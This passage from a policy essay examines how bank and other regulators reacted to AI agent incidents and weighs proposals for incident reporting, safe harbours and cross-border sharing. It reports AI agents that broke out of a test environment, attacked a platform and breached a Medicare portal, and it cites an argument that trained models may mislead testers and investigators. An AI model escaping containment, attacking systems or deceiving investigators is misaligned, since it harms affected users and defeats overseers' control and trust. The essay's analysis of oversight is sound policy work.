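The best evidence connecting the regulators' questions to the Hugging Face breach is *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, some of whom mentioned the danger of rogue agents undermining financial stability. Reuters itself brought up the breach as background and did not attribute the regulators' questions to it. The report also mentioned a hack of South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code. That hack alone would have given a bank regulator reason to ask about agents. It could also explain why regulators asked whether banks were using Chinese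 technology, a question with no obvious link to OpenAI's failed test.

Regulators gave only general reasons in public. New Zealand's announcement, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *RBNZ and FMA outline supervisory expectations on cyber and AI risks* (2026), refers to advances in AI but names no incident. The OCC presented its framework as a supplement to existing practice. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, issued a bulletin on generative and agentic AI that names no particular model, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*.

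Financial regulators acted on AI agents within about three months of the Hugging Face breach, but none of their supervisory letters, warnings or rules appears to cite the breach or Anthropic's disclosures as a reason. Ignorance can't explain this, as it may have for Australian officials who did not know about Michigan's averaged wages, because newspapers covered the breach. The regulators may have learned from it without saying so, or they may have been responding to the same advances in AI that made it possible.

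A comparison of what regulators issued suggests that the lesson changed as it spread. A bank that compares itself to Hugging Face would learn from the breach to expect faster and more persistent attacks, while one that compares itself to OpenAI would learn to worry about what its own agents will do. New Zealand's regulators mostly drew the first lesson and told firms to get basic cyber defences right, though they also asked boards to know where their business uses AI.

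The OCC's framework is closer to the second. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may classify its uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much agency it gives the AI and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The bank could apply stricter controls where an agent's failure or misuse could have more serious consequences. These ideas are useful to a bank that tests an agent next to its payments system, but OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is addressed to examiners and sets no new expectations for banks.

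Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, went further on agents that act for customers. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026) reports that its head, Chia Der Jiun, said safeguards were still too weak for people to share their login details with agents. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Under the October guidelines, a bank can't pass responsibility for a faulty agent to the company that built it (*Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, CNA, 2026).

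Australia's financial regulator, APRA, is worried about how much firms rely on the same suppliers. Its chair, John Lonsdale, said in November that two of its three concerns about AI had got worse, according to *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026). *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, explains that such dependence is hard to see because firms that buy from different suppliers may all rely on the same underlying model, and that no single firm or country can fully assess the danger. The paper also has a section on agents' reported activity, so it comes closer than most to learning from actual cases, but it describes itself as a contribution to research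 and imposes no requirements.

All of this concerns finance and does not show whether health, energy or telecoms regulators acted. The health sector was directly affected, since an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal. Warnings could reach energy and telecoms operators through CISA, which helps protect American critical infrastructure, including power grids and phone networks. If a developer reported a control near miss to CISA, the agency could warn the operators it already works with, as long as the developer's terms for sharing the report allowed it.

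### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. Only some of its seven recommendations concern passing lessons on.

| Recommendation | Does it help a lesson to move? |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Indirectly, by giving officials more cases to learn from |
| Cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use | Indirectly; the Hugging Face breach was one of these |
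| Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses | **Yes**, because an investigator produces the explanation that others need |
| Require more reliable ways to identify which agent acted | Indirectly, by helping victims and investigators trace an agent to its developer |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Indirectly, by preserving the evidence |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | **Yes**, because a guarded report contains little that others can use |
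| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | **Yes**, directly |

The seventh recommendation would fill a gap, since EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn. "Industry" here means the companies that build advanced AI. It makes sense to begin with them, because if Google learned from OpenAI's mistake, all of Google's customers would be safer. But a bank or hospital that sets up its own test environment would still not hear how OpenAI's had failed. Adding sector regulators to the recipients would be a fairly small change to the proposal, and it would get the lessons to the organisations that use agents.

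### Objections to wider reporting

Candour can increase a developer's liability here, as it can in reports under Article 73. Hoefer explains that a report candid enough to help another developer could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The usual answer is a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from their reports. It also proposed a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Either could encourage reporting, though a safe harbour would have to leave people such as Hugging Face's users able to seek compensation.

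Companies also have reasons to report late, or not to look for incidents. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal only after finishing its internal investigation, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. Most of that time passed before the company had noticed anything, so a strict reporting deadline would have done little about that part of the delay, and only better monitoring of the agents would have shortened it. But under a voluntary system, a company that monitors closely will have more embarrassing incidents to disclose than one that does not.

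A detailed account of how agents broke into a system could also help the next attacker. The Hugging Face case suggests this risk is manageable, since the two companies and the outside investigators all published reports within six weeks of OpenAI's admission. Bank supervisors need much less detail than security engineers, and could act on a statement such as "the test computer could reach the live system," which would give a hacker very little help.

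Some people worry that near misses would flood officials with reports, as happened in England, where hospitals filed two million reports a year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory reporting of the worst events can work alongside voluntary reporting of the rest. Requiring the developers of advanced models to report even near misses looks feasible, because there are few such companies and METR counted dozens of cases. It would be less feasible to require reports from every business that uses an agent.

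### Incidents with smaller models and deployed agents

Matias and Zhang think the missing incidents are at the businesses using agents. Laws such as New York's RAISE Act decide which models to cover partly by how much money and computing power went into training them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run a copy of a model whose weights are public, so its developer may never see what goes wrong.

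By early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Matias and Zhang report that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. They recommend basing the scope of reporting rules on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works. They also want reports from every company in the chain between the model's developer and its user, and an infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

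They argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The argument also applies to the Hugging Face inquiry. An investigator can establish from logs that 700 agents attacked a platform, but the agents' written explanations of why they did so are weaker evidence.

The argument about coverage is persuasive for sector regulators, because a hospital's or bank's agent will usually be a product built on someone else's model and used far from the developer's laboratory. But it does not show that agents built on small models have caused many serious accidents, and nobody has the figures. The known breakouts involved the largest developers partly because outsiders were watching those companies.

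On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures. The reports would come from governments, businesses and others who use AI, and would include serious failures that harmed nobody, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange the reports. They would test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Wong pointed to aviation as the model.

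The pilot could cover incidents that American and European rules handle badly, namely those below the legal thresholds and those that developers never see. It has weaknesses that hospitals also found when they used aviation's methods. Collecting reports is easier than finding people to analyse them, and participants would be free to ignore what they received. Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.
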